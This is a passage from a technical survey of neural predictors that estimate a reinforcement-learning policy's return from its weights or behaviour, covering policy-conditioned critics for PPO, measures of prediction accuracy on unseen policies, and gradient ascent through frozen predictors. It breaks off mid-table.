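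For V(s, θ) and Q(s, a, θ), the agent stores individual steps with the policy weights that produced them. Every 50 steps, it updates the predictor five times, with batches of 128, and then the policy once. The standard algorithm that Faccio and colleagues used for comparison alternates the two updates, making 50 of each every 50 steps, because an ordinary value function has to follow the policy closely. A predictor that covers many policies can stay fixed while the policy changes, which saves computation.

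On their tasks, V(θ) did at least as well as augmented random search, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that earn more reward. The models with a state input did very well in Swimmer and in a task where a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, but with larger policies they were slow to learn to balance a pendulum. All three versions failed in Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, while the comparison algorithm solved it quickly. Faccio and colleagues conjecture that searching through weights is hard in this task.

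How long can the agent keep using old data and an old predictor? Bai and colleagues derive a separate limit for each, for predictors that are linear in a fixed set of features. The limit on data depends on whether the old policy visited the situations that matter to the new one. In the simplest case, with one feature for each state–action pair, their measure is

C = Σ (new policy's share of visits to a pair) / (old policy's share)

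Suppose there are two pairs and the new policy visits them equally often. If the old policy did too, C = 0.5/0.5 + 0.5/0.5 = 2. If the old policy spent 99% of its time on one pair, C = 0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01, or about 50. The error bound grows in proportion to C, so the agent collects new data when C passes a threshold. The second limit is on how long the agent can reuse a predictor. After evaluating one policy, it can take several improvement steps with the same predictor, until the error in the gradient could have grown too much.

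Bai and colleagues also analyse which stored steps to learn from. Sampling old and new steps alike gives more varied data, but sampling recent steps better covers the situations the current policy encounters. Faccio and his coauthors favoured recent policies in Hopper because of the same trade-off. Bai and colleagues' proofs don't cover the neural networks used in their experiments. However, their agent learns all the dog and humanoid tasks with one set of hyperparameters and without several common stabilising tricks.

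### PPO with a policy-conditioned critic

An agent can also use the predictor without following its gradient. PPO evaluates actions with a critic, a value function that predicts the return from each state. If an action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, PPO makes that action more likely. A critic that lags behind an improving policy underestimates the policy's return, so PPO can make mediocre actions more likely too.

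Tang and colleagues replaced the ordinary critic V(s) with V(s, χ), where χ is a summary of the policy made of 64 numbers, and left PPO's rule for updating the policy unchanged. Each iteration has five stages:

1. Run the current policy for five episodes or 2,000 steps.
2. Compute its summary χ and store it with the recorded experience.
3. At intervals, train the critic on stored experience from earlier policies, each with its own summary, and update the encoder that produces the summaries.
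4. Train the critic on the current policy's returns.
5. Let PPO update the policy with the critic's estimates.

The store keeps the latest 200,000 steps, which amounts to about 100 policies at 2,000 steps each.

The expected benefit comes between the fifth stage and the next first stage, when the policy has changed but the critic has seen no data from the new one. Suppose the true value of a state rises from 50 to 60. An ordinary critic that estimated 52 for the old policy still estimates 52, an error of 8. If V(s, χ) gives 52 for the old summary and 55 for the new one, its error is 5. Tang and colleagues prove that the new estimate is the better starting point whenever the errors on the two policies (here 2 and 5) sum to no more than the change in true value (here 10). We cannot check this condition in advance, because the error on the new policy is unknown. In their tests, the advantage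 was usually largest where the policy was changing quickly.

They trained the encoder in three ways. The first uses only the critic's own loss. The second adds a contrastive loss, which gives similar summaries to two versions of the same policy and different summaries to different policies:

L = −log [ exp(χᵀWχ⁺) / (exp(χᵀWχ⁺) + Σ exp(χᵀWχ⁻)) ]

Here χ⁺ is the summary of the same policy with a random 10% or 20% of its weights masked out, the χ⁻ are summaries of other policies in the batch, and W is a learned matrix used to score similarity. If the matching pair scores 3 and two other pairs score 1 and 0, the fraction is 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7 + 1) = 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If the matching pair scores only 1, the loss rises to 0.86. The loss helped, although the choice of matching pairs is questionable because masking a tenth of the weights may change a policy's behaviour more than a PPO update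 does.

The third way adds a policy-recovery loss. A decoder receives a state and the summary, and has to reproduce the policy's action:

L = −E[log π̄(a | s, χ)]

where π̄ is the decoder's probability for the action that the policy took. A summary can only score well if it preserves behaviour. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026) uses the same idea, with a representation from which one network recovers the policy and others recover its values under several different reward functions.

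The table gives average returns over ten runs, taking the best evaluation in each run.

| Task | Plain PPO | Random summary | Raw parameters | Encoder, critic loss only | Encoder, contrastive | Encoder, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,621 | 2,470 | 2,325 | 3,171 | 3,725 | 3,175 |
| Hopper | 1,639 | 1,226 | 1,097 | 2,085 | 2,351 | 2,214 |
| Walker | 1,505 | 1,269 | 317 | 1,856 | 2,038 | 2,044 |
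| Ant | 2,835 | 2,742 | 2,143 | 3,581 | 4,019 | 3,784 |
| Double pendulum | 9,344 | 9,355 | 8,856 | 9,357 | 9,355 | 9,355 |
| Lunar lander | 219 | 226 | −22 | 238 | 239 | 234 |

On Ant, the encoder with the contrastive loss beat plain PPO by 42%, while raw parameters did 24% worse than plain PPO. Summaries computed from state–action pairs also beat plain PPO on every task, and the contrastive version scored 3,632 on Ant.

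Two controls suggest that the gain did not come only from the new critic's extra training on old experience, which plain PPO throws away. The first gave each policy a random summary, which kept the extra training but removed the information about the policy, and it produced no gain on the four walking tasks. The second trained the ordinary critic for more passes over the latest data, which did not help either.

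Although raw parameters contain all the information about the policy, they did worse than random summaries on all six tasks. A critic can learn to ignore 64 random numbers, but it is harder to ignore or use up to about 10,000 weights that all drift slowly during training.

Tang and colleagues left common refinements, such as normalised observations, out of both the PPO baseline and their own version to keep the comparison clean, and they searched for good encoder settings. The gain might therefore be smaller against a well-tuned PPO. Their method also took three to four hours for two million steps, compared with about two for plain PPO.

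### Scaling up to thousands of policies at once

Bohlinger and Peters returned to the simplest version, V(θ) with raw weights as input and squared error as the loss, and trained it on far more data. They first repeated the Cart Pole task with 1 to 16 parallel environments, each running a different noisy copy of the policy. More copies made learning faster, though going beyond eight helped little, and every setting eventually reached the maximum return of 500.

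Their main task is a version of Ant in which the robot should walk forward at 2 metres per second. The reward at each step is

r = exp(−|v − (2, 0)|²/0.25)

where v is the horizontal velocity. At the right speed, an episode of 1,000 steps earns 1,000 points. A steady 1.5 metres per second earns about 368, 1 metre per second about 18, and standing still almost nothing. The return is therefore nearly flat among slow policies, which gives a predictor few differences to learn from early in training.

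To solve the task, they changed the loop in several ways:

- In each round, 4,096 noisy copies run at once. The store also holds 4,096 policies and so does each training batch, so the predictor learns only from fresh copies.
- The noise depends on the size of each weight. A weight ω changes by a random amount between −0.3ω and 0.3ω, so a weight of 0.1 moves by up to 0.03 and a weight of 0.01 by up to 0.003.
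- After each improvement step, they clip every policy weight to between −0.1 and 0.1.
- The learning rate of the policy falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ over the course of training.

Without clipping, the policy's weights kept growing as it followed the predictor's gradient, which took the policy further from those the predictor had learned about. Penalising large weights also works, but Bohlinger and Peters found the strength of the penalty harder to tune. They regard clipping and the scaled noise as the keys to stable training.

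With this recipe, the agent solved the task and was competitive with PPO and soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm. It performed well with at least 2,048 environments but struggled to reach a quarter of the maximum return with fewer. This test doesn't show whether the predictor needs that many different policies or just batches that large, because the batch size always equalled the number of environments.

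The method uses far more experience than earlier work. One round of 4,096 full episodes takes about 4.1 million steps, as many as a whole Ant run in the PPO experiments of Tang and colleagues. The simulator runs on a graphics card at up to three million steps per second, so a round can take less than two seconds. The method would be impractical on a physical robot or in a slow simulator.

They then compared inputs to the predictor:

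| Input | Result on Ant |
|---|---|
| raw weights | solves the task |
| actions on 200 learned probing states | falls short of raw weights |
| probing-state actions and raw weights | better than the actions alone, still poor |
| features from equivariant layers | falls short of raw weights |
| equivariant features and raw weights | matches raw weights, learns slightly faster |

The third row is the most informative. Its input includes all the raw weights used in the first row, so missing information cannot explain why adding the actions made training worse. One possible cause is that the probing states change throughout training, so the same policy has a different fingerprint from one update to the next. In a fixed collection, the predictor trains on each policy many times and can adjust, but here the policies also change every round.

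### Why studies disagree about the best representation

Four studies have compared raw weights with an alternative on policies, and only one came out in favour of raw weights.

| Study | Task | Policies in the training data | Use of the predictor | Best input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harb and colleagues | Cart Pole | 1,000 random networks | ascent through a frozen predictor | fingerprint |
| Faccio and colleagues (2022) | Swimmer | latest 10,000 noisy copies | ascent while the agent learns | fingerprint |
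| Tang and colleagues | six control tasks | about the last 100 policies of one run | better value estimates for PPO | learned summary |
| Bohlinger and Peters | Ant | 4,096 fresh noisy copies | ascent while the agent learns | raw weights |

Weight symmetries probably explain part of the disagreement, since they are a problem for random networks but barely affect noisy copies of one policy. The noise Bohlinger and Peters use changes no weight by more than 30%, so every weight keeps its sign.

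The amount of data also matters, because a short summary of the weights is most useful when there are few policies to train on. Tang and colleagues trained a critic on thousands of weights from about 100 stored policies, which all lay on a single path through weight space. Bohlinger and Peters used 4,096 policies per round, scattered in random directions around the current one.

The predictors also have different jobs. Near the current policy θ, the return of a noisy copy is roughly

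R ≈ J(θ) + gᵀε + chance

where ε is the noise in the weights and g is the gradient of the expected return. An agent that only wants to take its next step needs g and nothing else. With raw weights as input, even a linear predictor can estimate g from enough fresh copies. This is close to how evolutionary methods work, and Faccio and colleagues themselves compare V(θ) to the fitness function in evolution. The predictor of Bohlinger and Peters may owe its success to being a good local gradient estimator, in which case it would tell us little about raw weights as a basis for scoring unfamiliar policies. PPO's critic, by contrast, needs accurate values for a policy it has not seen, and a frozen predictor has to remain useful over hundreds of steps.

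Symmetries and local gradients do not explain all the results. Faccio and his coauthors also used noisy copies in their 2022 experiments, and fingerprints still did better than raw weights on Swimmer. Their agent kept thousands of older policies, so its predictor had to cover a wider region of weight space, and Swimmer seems to need only a few well-chosen actions. Tang and colleagues suspect that probing states become hard to learn when observations have many dimensions. This could make fingerprints less effective on Ant, where each of the 200 probing states has 34 numbers. Tuning may also matter. Bohlinger and Peters present their clipping, noise and learning rates as a way to scale up raw weights, and fingerprints might need different settings.

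A fair test would use the same stored policies and returns, the same loss and the same predictor size, and change only the input. None of the four studies compared fingerprints with a contrastively trained summary in this way. Until someone does, fingerprints or a learned summary are a sensible default for policies from separate training runs or random initialisation, and raw weights are a sensible default for large numbers of fresh copies of a single policy.

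## How accurate predictions are for policies outside the training set

Most papers on return predictors judge accuracy indirectly, by using the predictor to improve a policy and reporting the resulting policy's measured return. If the return improves, the predictor was useful for choosing changes to the policy, but its estimates may still be badly wrong. Few papers directly compare predicted and measured returns on unseen policies. Only three of the main studies give a number for this comparison: Tang and colleagues report a loss, Moulin and Elbers a correlation, and Wang and colleagues a squared error. Harb and colleagues plot the error on held-out policies for their two-state environment, but they judge their Cart Pole and Swimmer predictors only by using them to improve policies.

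### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a predictor gives estimates Ĵᵢ for N unseen policies whose true expected returns are Jᵢ. Four kinds of measure are in common use.

- The mean squared error is (1/N) Σ (Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ)². Its size depends on the units of reward, so it is easier to interpret as R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/Var(J). A predictor that does worse than always guessing the average return has a negative R².
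- The Pearson correlation measures how closely the predictions follow a straight line when plotted against the true returns. It ignores the slope and height of the line, provided the slope is positive.
- Rank correlations use only the order of the policies. Spearman's coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.
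- Regret is the return lost by trusting the predictor's first choice: the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy with the highest prediction.

Here are five invented policies and two invented predictors.

| Policy | True return | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 40 | 11 | 38 |
| 3 | 60 | 12 | 61 |
| 4 | 80 | 15 | 91 |
| 5 | 100 | 25 | 89 |

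| Measure | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 2,619 | 50 |
| R² | −2.27 | 0.94 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Spearman's coefficient | 1 | 0.9 |
| Kendall's τ | 1 | 0.8 |
| Regret | 0 | 20 |

Predictor A ranks the five policies correctly, but its values are so low that guessing 60 every time would give less than a third of its squared error. A predictor trained only on bad policies could easily behave like this. It is good enough for picking the best of the five but useless for deciding whether a policy is safe to use. If the required return is 50, all five predictions fall below it, although three of the policies meet it. Predictor B is never wrong by more than 11 points, but it swaps the top two policies, so choosing the one it ranks first gives a return 20 points lower than the best policy's.

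A's errors are easier to correct than B's. After measuring the returns of a few policies, one can fit a straight line from predictions to returns, which could raise A's R² to as much as 0.88², or 0.77. The same correction would not change how B ranks the policies, so B's regret would stay at 20.

Low error and good choices also come apart in real data. Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, worked with image classifiers rather than policies. They predicted each network's final accuracy from checkpoints saved partway through training, then used the predictions to decide which runs to stop. They kept all the checkpoints of a run on the same side of the split. Compared with LCNet, an established method that extrapolates the accuracy curve, the best predictors using learned codes of the weights reduced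 the typical error by a median of 38%. The best predictors using simple weight statistics managed 32%. But the statistics led to better choices in the three collections where networks differed most:

| Basis for ranking the runs | Regret, in percentage points of accuracy | Share of the truly best networks kept |
|---|---|---|
| current accuracy | 6.43 | 0.11 |
| LCNet | 2.47 | 0.10 |
| accuracy and loss so far | 0.51 | 0.20 |
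| the same, with weight statistics | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| the same, with averaged weight codes | 1.85 | 0.44 |
| the same, with a transformer reading the codes | 9.91 | 0.19 |

Most of the fall in regret came from using the record of accuracy and loss, which every training run produces. Adding weight statistics removed much of the remaining regret and kept far more of the best networks. In the six collections of more uniform networks, Städeli and colleagues found that even ranking by current accuracy gave a regret of only about half a percentage point, because the top networks were nearly interchangeable. A policy in training also has a record of returns, so a forecast based on its weights should at least beat one based on that record.

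### Six meanings of "unseen"

An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows how the test policies differ from the training policies. The table lists six kinds of difference, roughly from easiest to hardest, and the direct tests of each.

| What is new about the test policy | Direct test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| only the random draw, from the same population | Harb and colleagues, two states | curves show good predictions |
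| | Tang and colleagues, moving point | loss of 2.071, against 1.782 in training |
| | Wang and colleagues, four games | R² from 0.09 to 0.72 with learned summaries of behaviour |
| it is the next step of a known run | Tang and colleagues, seven control tasks | error usually below that of an ordinary critic |
| it comes from a run with a new seed | Moulin and Elbers, two games | correlations from 0.42 to 0.94 |
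| a different algorithm trained it | none in the main studies | |
| it has a different architecture | none in the main studies | |
| it runs in a changed environment | none in the main studies | |

The order is only approximate, because a policy can differ from the training policies in its weights, its return, or both. The next policy in a run has nearly the same weights as the current one, so a predictor can do well by changing its estimate very little. But if training is going well, the next policy also has a slightly higher return than any in the training set, so the predictor has to extrapolate. A policy from a new seed may perform about as well as the training policies but have completely different weights.

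### New policies from the same population

In the two-state environment, a policy is a point in a unit square. The average distance from a test point to the nearest of the 20 training points is about 0.12, so the predictor only has to interpolate between nearby points.

Tang and colleagues' random networks for Point Walker, a moving-point task, provide a harder test. The policy observes six numbers describing its position and outputs a step in the plane. The reward is proportional to the change in a utility that depends only on position. Each policy has 26 parameters, so even 16,000 training examples cover the parameter space thinly. By a rough calculation, the nearest training policy is about half as far from a test policy as a randomly chosen one is, so using the nearest policy's return as the prediction would not work well.

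The average loss over six trials was 1.782 on training policies and 2.071 on test policies. The 16% gap means that the model had not simply memorised its training set. The accuracy of the predictions is harder to judge because the loss depends on the scale of the returns, and without their variance, 2.071 can't be converted into an R². The model takes a state as well as a policy, so the loss is averaged over both.

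Part of the loss may be unavoidable because episodes last ten steps and the six inputs do not include the current step. A policy that reaches the same spot at step 2 and at step 8 has different amounts of reward still to come, but the model must predict the same value at both steps. This would raise the loss on both training and test policies.

Wang and colleagues report figures that are easier to interpret, because they compare each squared error with that of guessing the average payoff. The proportional reduction in error is therefore the R². Predictions from raw weights did not beat guessing the average in either of the two simplified poker games. Predictions from summaries of behaviour were much better. Wang and colleagues recorded each policy's games against other policies from the population, then used one of two encoders to turn the recordings into 128 numbers. One encoder was trained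 with a contrastive loss, and the other learned to imitate the policy's actions and tell policies apart. A linear predictor then used the 128 numbers to estimate the policy's payoff against an opponent that plays at random.

| Game | Possible situations | R², full list of action probabilities | R², contrastive encoder | R², imitation encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
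| Leduc poker | 936 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Liar's dice | about 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | about 500,000 | list too long | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The imitation encoder did best in the three larger games, probably because it is trained to predict a policy's actions, which determine its payoff, while a contrastive loss only trains an encoder to distinguish policies. These predictors still need rollouts to produce recorded games, but they don't need games against the opponent in question.

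All these policies had random weights. Wang and colleagues also tested Kuhn poker policies trained with PSRO, an algorithm that repeatedly trains the best response to a mixture of earlier policies. The R² of the contrastive encoder fell from 0.71 to 0.20 because trained policies earn more similar payoffs, which left less variance to explain. Its typical error, the square root of the mean squared error, fell slightly, from 0.155 to 0.138. Predictions from raw weights were far worse for these trained policies, with more than three times the squared error of guessing the average.

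An experiment by Wang and colleagues comes close to measuring regret. For each of 50 unseen opponents, they tried to choose the best counter-strategy from a library of 450 policies. They predicted each policy's payoff from its known results against opponents with similar contrastive summaries.

| Method of choice | Payoff in liar's dice | Payoff in Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| best candidate for each opponent, known in hindsight | 0.538 | 1.899 |
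| summaries of the opponent | 0.351 | 0.935 |
| the candidate with the best average, every time | 0.343 | 0.923 |
| random choice | −0.006 | −0.221 |

The summaries reduced the regret in liar's dice from 0.195 to 0.187, or 4%, and the gain in Leduc poker could easily be chance. Yet a linear predictor using summaries of both players explained 42% of the variance in individual match-up payoffs in liar's dice. Much of that variance may come from some policies being better than others against everyone. Choosing a counter-strategy requires knowing which policy does unusually well against a particular opponent, and the summaries contain little usable information about that.

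### The next policy in a training run

Tang and colleagues also measured how well a policy-conditioned critic predicts the values of a policy it has not yet trained on. They ran PPO on seven simulated control tasks, using very small policies with two layers of eight units. They trained a second critic alongside PPO's ordinary one, similar in size but also given the policy's raw weights. PPO did not use this second critic, so they compared both critics on the same sequence of policies.

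After each PPO update, the researchers ran the new policy and compared its returns with two critics' estimates, both before and after the critics trained on the new data. Averaged over six trials, the critic that took the policy as an input had lower error than the other critic at nearly every point in both comparisons.

The ordinary critic is a sensible baseline because an estimate carried over from the old policy can be hard to beat. In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026), which covers networks other than policies, forecasters trained on the histories of 200 runs were less accurate at epoch 48 than using the current value as the forecast.

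However, some of the policy-conditioned critic's advantage may come from its extra training on earlier policies' data. The random-summary control from the main PPO experiments would help test this here too. The policy's learning rate was also only 0.0001, so each new policy was close to the last. Bai and colleagues note that this line of work mainly studies generalisation along a single path of improvement. The results do not show whether the critic could score a policy from another run.

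### Predicting scores on new levels of a game

Moulin and Elbers provide the most direct evidence about trained policies from separate runs. In Minigrid, they scored each agent on 1,000 new levels. The game has few distinct mazes, so they added small random changes to the observations. The score therefore measures tolerance of noise as well as performance in new mazes.

The study compared two predictors. One joins the policy's weight matrices into a single array and processes it with a convolutional network, as if it were an image. Convolutional filters detect patterns among neighbouring entries, which makes them an odd choice for weights, since hidden units have no natural order. But the inputs are ordered, because they correspond to cells of the agent's view, so patterns along the input dimension of the first matrix could be meaningful.

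The other predictor is an ordinary network that takes summary statistics of each layer's weights as input. Moulin and Elbers kept only the statistics that correlated well with the score, which left 11 of 21 for Minigrid and 9 for CoinRun. This removed all the means and medians. The remaining statistics (variances, quartiles and extremes) mostly describe how widely the weights are spread.

| Game | Correlation, convolutional network | Correlation, weight statistics |
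|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | 0.941 | 0.885 |
| CoinRun | 0.423 | 0.568 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in returns that the predictor explains after the best straight-line correction. In Minigrid, this is 89% for the convolutional network and 78% for the statistics. In CoinRun, it is 18% for the convolutional network and 32% for the statistics. Moulin and Elbers count any correlation above 0.5 as a usable signal, and only the statistics exceed that threshold in both games.

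The two CoinRun correlations may differ less than they appear to. The plots show 100 test agents for the convolutional network and 150 for the weight statistics. If the correlations were computed from those agents, their 95% intervals are about 0.25 to 0.57 and 0.45 to 0.67, which overlap. Noise in the measured scores probably doesn't explain why the CoinRun correlations are low. CoinRun rewards lie between 0 and 10, so averaging over 500 levels leaves a standard error of at most 0.22. Noise alone could limit the correlation to 0.568 only if the agents' true scores had a standard deviation of about 0.15 or less. A more likely reason is that the agents, each trained on 20 levels for only 150,000 steps, differ in ways that the spread of their weights does not reflect.

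Moulin and Elbers then added the prediction to PPO's loss:

L = L_PPO − 0.5 G(θ)

Here G(θ) is the statistics-based predictor's score for the current policy. A higher predicted score lowers the loss, so each update balances reward on the training levels against predicted performance on new ones. The predictor stays frozen because the optimiser could otherwise lower the loss by changing the predictor instead of the policy.

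In each game, 30 agents trained with standard PPO and 30 with the modified version, for a million steps. Every 50,000 steps, they were tested on 1,000 new levels, which differed from those used to build the predictor. The modified version had the higher average score throughout training in both games.

The result is encouraging but weak evidence that the predictions were accurate. The Minigrid predictor was trained on agents with two million steps of training, but PPO used it from the first step, on agents that trained for at most a million. The CoinRun predictor was trained on agents with 150,000 steps and scored agents with up to a million. So for most of the training, the policies came from a different population than the one the predictor was trained on. Because the predictor's inputs describe the spread of the weights, the added term may also work like an ordinary penalty or bonus on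 weight size. Training a third group of agents with such a penalty and no predictor would show whether the predictor contributes anything more.

Moulin and Elbers also chose the coefficient of 0.5 by trying values between 0 and 2 and keeping the one with the largest gain. If they used the same test levels for that choice, the reported gain is somewhat too high. A fair comparison would also count the computation needed for the predictor. Training its CoinRun agents took 450 million steps, enough for 450 training runs of a million steps each, from which one could pick the best agent by testing.

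### What else a predictor may detect in the weights

Moulin and Elbers trained all the agents in a dataset for the same number of steps, but agents can make different amounts of progress in that time. An agent that never finds the goal gets almost no reward to learn from, so its weights may stay close to their initial values, while the weights of an agent that finds the goal early will change much more. Statistics about the spread of the weights are well suited to telling these two agents apart.

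An invented example shows how far this alone could go. Suppose half the agents solved their training maze and score 0.6 on new mazes on average, while the other half failed and score 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. A predictor that detects only whether an agent solved its own maze has a correlation of

0.25/√(0.25² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.93

This is about as high as the best Minigrid result, although the predictor cannot distinguish good from mediocre agents within either group. PPO records the training return, so the weights aren't needed to find out whether an agent solved its training maze.

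The training level could also affect accuracy. Agents probably learn more general behaviour on some Minigrid mazes than on others. If several agents trained on the same maze, a predictor could learn to recognise the maze from the weights and predict the typical score of agents trained there. It would then fail on agents from a maze outside its training set. Moulin and Elbers report no control for this.

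Städeli and colleagues tested predictions from weight statistics on a collection of networks that differed in width. Selecting networks by these predictions kept 99% of the best ones. They caution that the predictor may have inferred the width, which affects both the statistics and the final accuracy, and suggest comparing it with a predictor that receives the configuration directly.

For policies, several controls would separate these explanations:

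- Predict the score from the training return alone, then from the training return and the weights together. Only the improvement is evidence for the weights.
- Compute the correlation among agents with similar training returns, or only among those that solved their training level.
- Hold out whole training levels, so that no test agent shares a level with a training agent.
- Train many agents on the same level with different seeds, and check whether the predictor can rank them.
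- Save checkpoints at different stages, and check whether the predictor still ranks agents correctly when a longer-trained agent generalises worse.

The first two need no new training runs, because they use only the existing agents and their logs.

### New algorithms, architectures and environments

The clearest evidence that predictions may fail on policies outside the training set comes from forecasts of other networks' training. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* compares several forecasters on families of runs left out of the training data. When trained on 100 runs, two of the forecasters made extreme errors on two of these families. One of the two, the snapshot model, had a mean error of 70.0 at epoch 48, compared with 0.418 for a forecaster that used a more compact description of the network's state. When the training data included every family, the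 snapshot model's error was 0.279, slightly better than the compact forecaster's 0.288, so a test on familiar families alone would have favoured the snapshot model.

No comparable test exists for return predictors, but *Lever* includes an indirect one. Its predictor estimates returns from summaries of behaviour in small grid worlds. It ranks both the policies stored in a library and new ones made by combining them, so it has to score some policies that did not come from an ordinary training run. Its training set includes a strong, a middling and a weak checkpoint from each run. To avoid data leakage, the predictor at each stage trains only on policies that would already be in the library.

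*Lever* shows the predictor's fit as a scatter plot and otherwise evaluates it by the policies it selects. Keeping several top-ranked candidates for each subtask, instead of only the first, raised the final return, and keeping three gave most of the gain. This suggests that the best candidate often ranked near the top but not first. With policies trained by deep reinforcement learning, the final return was below that of the best available policy, partly because of ranking errors.

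The closest result for new architectures comes from Faccio and colleagues, who used a predictor trained on deeper networks to improve a linear policy. The closest for changed environments comes from Raileanu and colleagues. Both groups judge their models mainly by the returns of the resulting policies.

Stricter splits are practical when data come from many sources. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests forecasts based on logged curves, not weights, for 150 reinforcement-learning runs from more than 20 public projects. The runs form two sets with no project in common, and no project supplies more than a quarter of the runs. A collection of policies assembled in the same way, with several algorithms and network layouts for each task, would let researchers directly test the cases that the main studies leave out.

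## Searching for better policies by raising the predicted return

A return predictor is a differentiable function of a policy's weights, so its gradient shows how to change the weights to raise the predicted return. Ascent through the predictor starts from some policy, often a randomly initialised one, and repeats one update:

θ ← θ + η × (gradient of Ĵ(θ) with respect to θ)

Here η is the step size. The predictor's weights stay frozen, as do its probing states if it has any. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the networks and requires no new episodes. The randomness of new episodes therefore can't affect the gradient, but any error in Ĵ can. Harb and colleagues describe the gradient as low in variance but biased.

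### Ascent in the two-state environment

In the two-state environment from the first section, a policy consists of the probabilities of taking the first action in state 1 and in state 2. Harb and colleagues started from the policy (0.5, 0). If an episode is equally likely to begin in either state, this policy's expected return is −0.490, and the exact gradient is (−0.54, 0.48). A step with η = 0.1 leads to the policy (0.446, 0.048) and raises the return to −0.438.

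The best policy is (1, 1), so this step moves the first number away from its best value. Giving up reward to reach state 2 is a waste if the agent soon leaves, as in the earlier comparison of Q values. As the second number rises, the agent stays in state 2 longer, and the gradient for the first number eventually changes sign.

Harb and colleagues took 100 steps along the exact gradient and 100 along the gradient of a predictor trained on 20 policies. The two gradients differed mainly near the edges of the policy space. The search using the learned gradient took a noisier path, but both searches reached the best policy.

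### Why a successful search does not show accurate predictions

Gradient ascent uses only the slope of the predictor. A predictor that outputs J/10 + 500, where J is the true return, is wrong about nearly every policy, but its gradient always points in the right direction. Conversely, a predictor with small errors can have a gradient that points the wrong way. Suppose a policy has a single weight x, with J(x) = x and predicted return Ĵ(x) = x + 0.5 sin(10x). The prediction is never off by more than 0.5, but its slope, 1 + 5 cos(10x), varies between −4 and 6. Ascent in small steps gets stuck at a local maximum of Ĵ less than 0.63 from its starting point, although the true return keeps rising with x.

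A small enough step along the predicted gradient raises the true return whenever the predicted gradient is less than 90 degrees from the true one. Finding a better policy this way is therefore evidence only that the predicted gradient was roughly right along one path.

### Results of ascent through a frozen predictor

For Swimmer, Harb and colleagues took 1,000 ascent steps from each of five random policies with one hidden layer of 30 units. All five final policies scored higher than the published results for three standard algorithms, and the best reached about 250. Faccio and colleagues report a final return of about 180 for this method. Both figures can be right if 180 is roughly the average of the five policies.

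The three standard algorithms are weak baselines on Swimmer because they discount future rewards. In Faccio and colleagues' 2020 experiments, augmented random search, which does not discount, averaged a return of 239 with one hidden layer of 32 units. It used a million time steps, whereas Harb and colleagues ran a million episodes to train their predictor.

Since Cart Pole, where ascent led from poor training policies to near-optimal ones, the clearest comparisons with the training data come from Faccio and his coauthors:

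| Predictor's training policies | Best of them | Policies found by ascent |
|---|---|---|
| linear, Swimmer, 100,000 time steps | 225 | 297 on average |
| linear, Swimmer, fragments of episodes | 58 | 237, later 167 |
| digit classifiers close to guessing | at most 12% accuracy | about 65% accuracy |
| deep networks, Swimmer, used to improve a linear policy | 360 | 345 on average |

For the first row, the researchers paused a learning agent, froze its predictor and trained five new linear policies from random starting weights. The new policies did better than the agent's current policy and every noisy copy it had run. The researchers tuned the step size for this task. When they used one step size for all tasks, new linear policies still performed about as well as the learning agent.

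With two hidden layers of 64 units, the results were much worse. The new policies matched the agent only in simple tasks, such as driving a car up a hill, and only early in training. Faccio and colleagues suggest that the match doesn't last because the agent's stored policies move far from typical random networks as it learns, so a new random policy starts in a region where the predictor has little data.

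For the digit classifiers, Faccio and colleagues added noise to randomly initialised networks and discarded any above 12% accuracy. They trained the predictor on each network's loss rather than its accuracy. Two networks with 11% accuracy can assign quite different probabilities to the right digits, so the training data contained more information than the 12% limit suggests.

The linear policy in the last row, with a return of 345, did not beat the best training policy. But linear policies that learned directly in the environment averaged 350 in the 2020 experiments, so 345 is close to what we can expect from a linear policy.

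Ascent can find a policy better than any in the data. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022), a set of test problems for finding good designs from a fixed record of past ones, explains how this can happen when the objective is a sum of separate parts. Suppose a policy has two weights and its return is 50 − x² − y². The policies (0, 5) and (5, 0) each have one weight at its best value, 0, and earn 25. A predictor that has learned the effect of each weight separately will rate (0, 0) highest, and that policy earns 50. The weights of a neural network interact, so its return is only partly a sum of separate parts.

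### Choosing the final policy with rollouts

Computing the gradient needs no new data, but the algorithm Harb and colleagues published also runs the policy after every ascent step and records the return. It then outputs the policy with the highest recorded return across all steps and starting points. The search therefore uses new data to choose which policy to keep, although Harb and colleagues present it as needing none. With five starts of 1,000 steps, the algorithm needs at least 5,000 episodes. That is few compared with the million in the training set, but it could be far too many on a physical robot.

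The Swimmer results do not depend on this selection, since all five policies beat the standard algorithms at the end of their ascent. But selection matters a great deal in practice. A policy can improve for 100 steps and then get worse while its predicted return keeps rising, and only rollouts can reliably show where it peaked.

Choosing the highest of many single-episode returns also favours lucky episodes. If 5,000 policies are equally good and their returns vary with a standard deviation of 20, the highest return will be more than 70 points above their true average. A better method is to save a policy every 100 steps, which gives 50 candidates from five starts, and run each for ten episodes. This takes 500 episodes instead of 5,000. The policy with the highest average return then needs to be measured again on new episodes, like any policy picked for a high measured return.

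### How ascent exploits the predictor's errors

Trabucco and colleagues compare the problem to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. A search for the highest prediction finds good policies, but also ones that the predictor overrates. The two kinds are hard to tell apart because a policy better than any in the data usually has to differ from those policies.

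To see how strong the effect can be, suppose the candidates' true returns have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the predictor adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The table shows the expected results of choosing the candidate with the highest prediction.

| Candidates | Its predicted return | Its true return | Best true return available |
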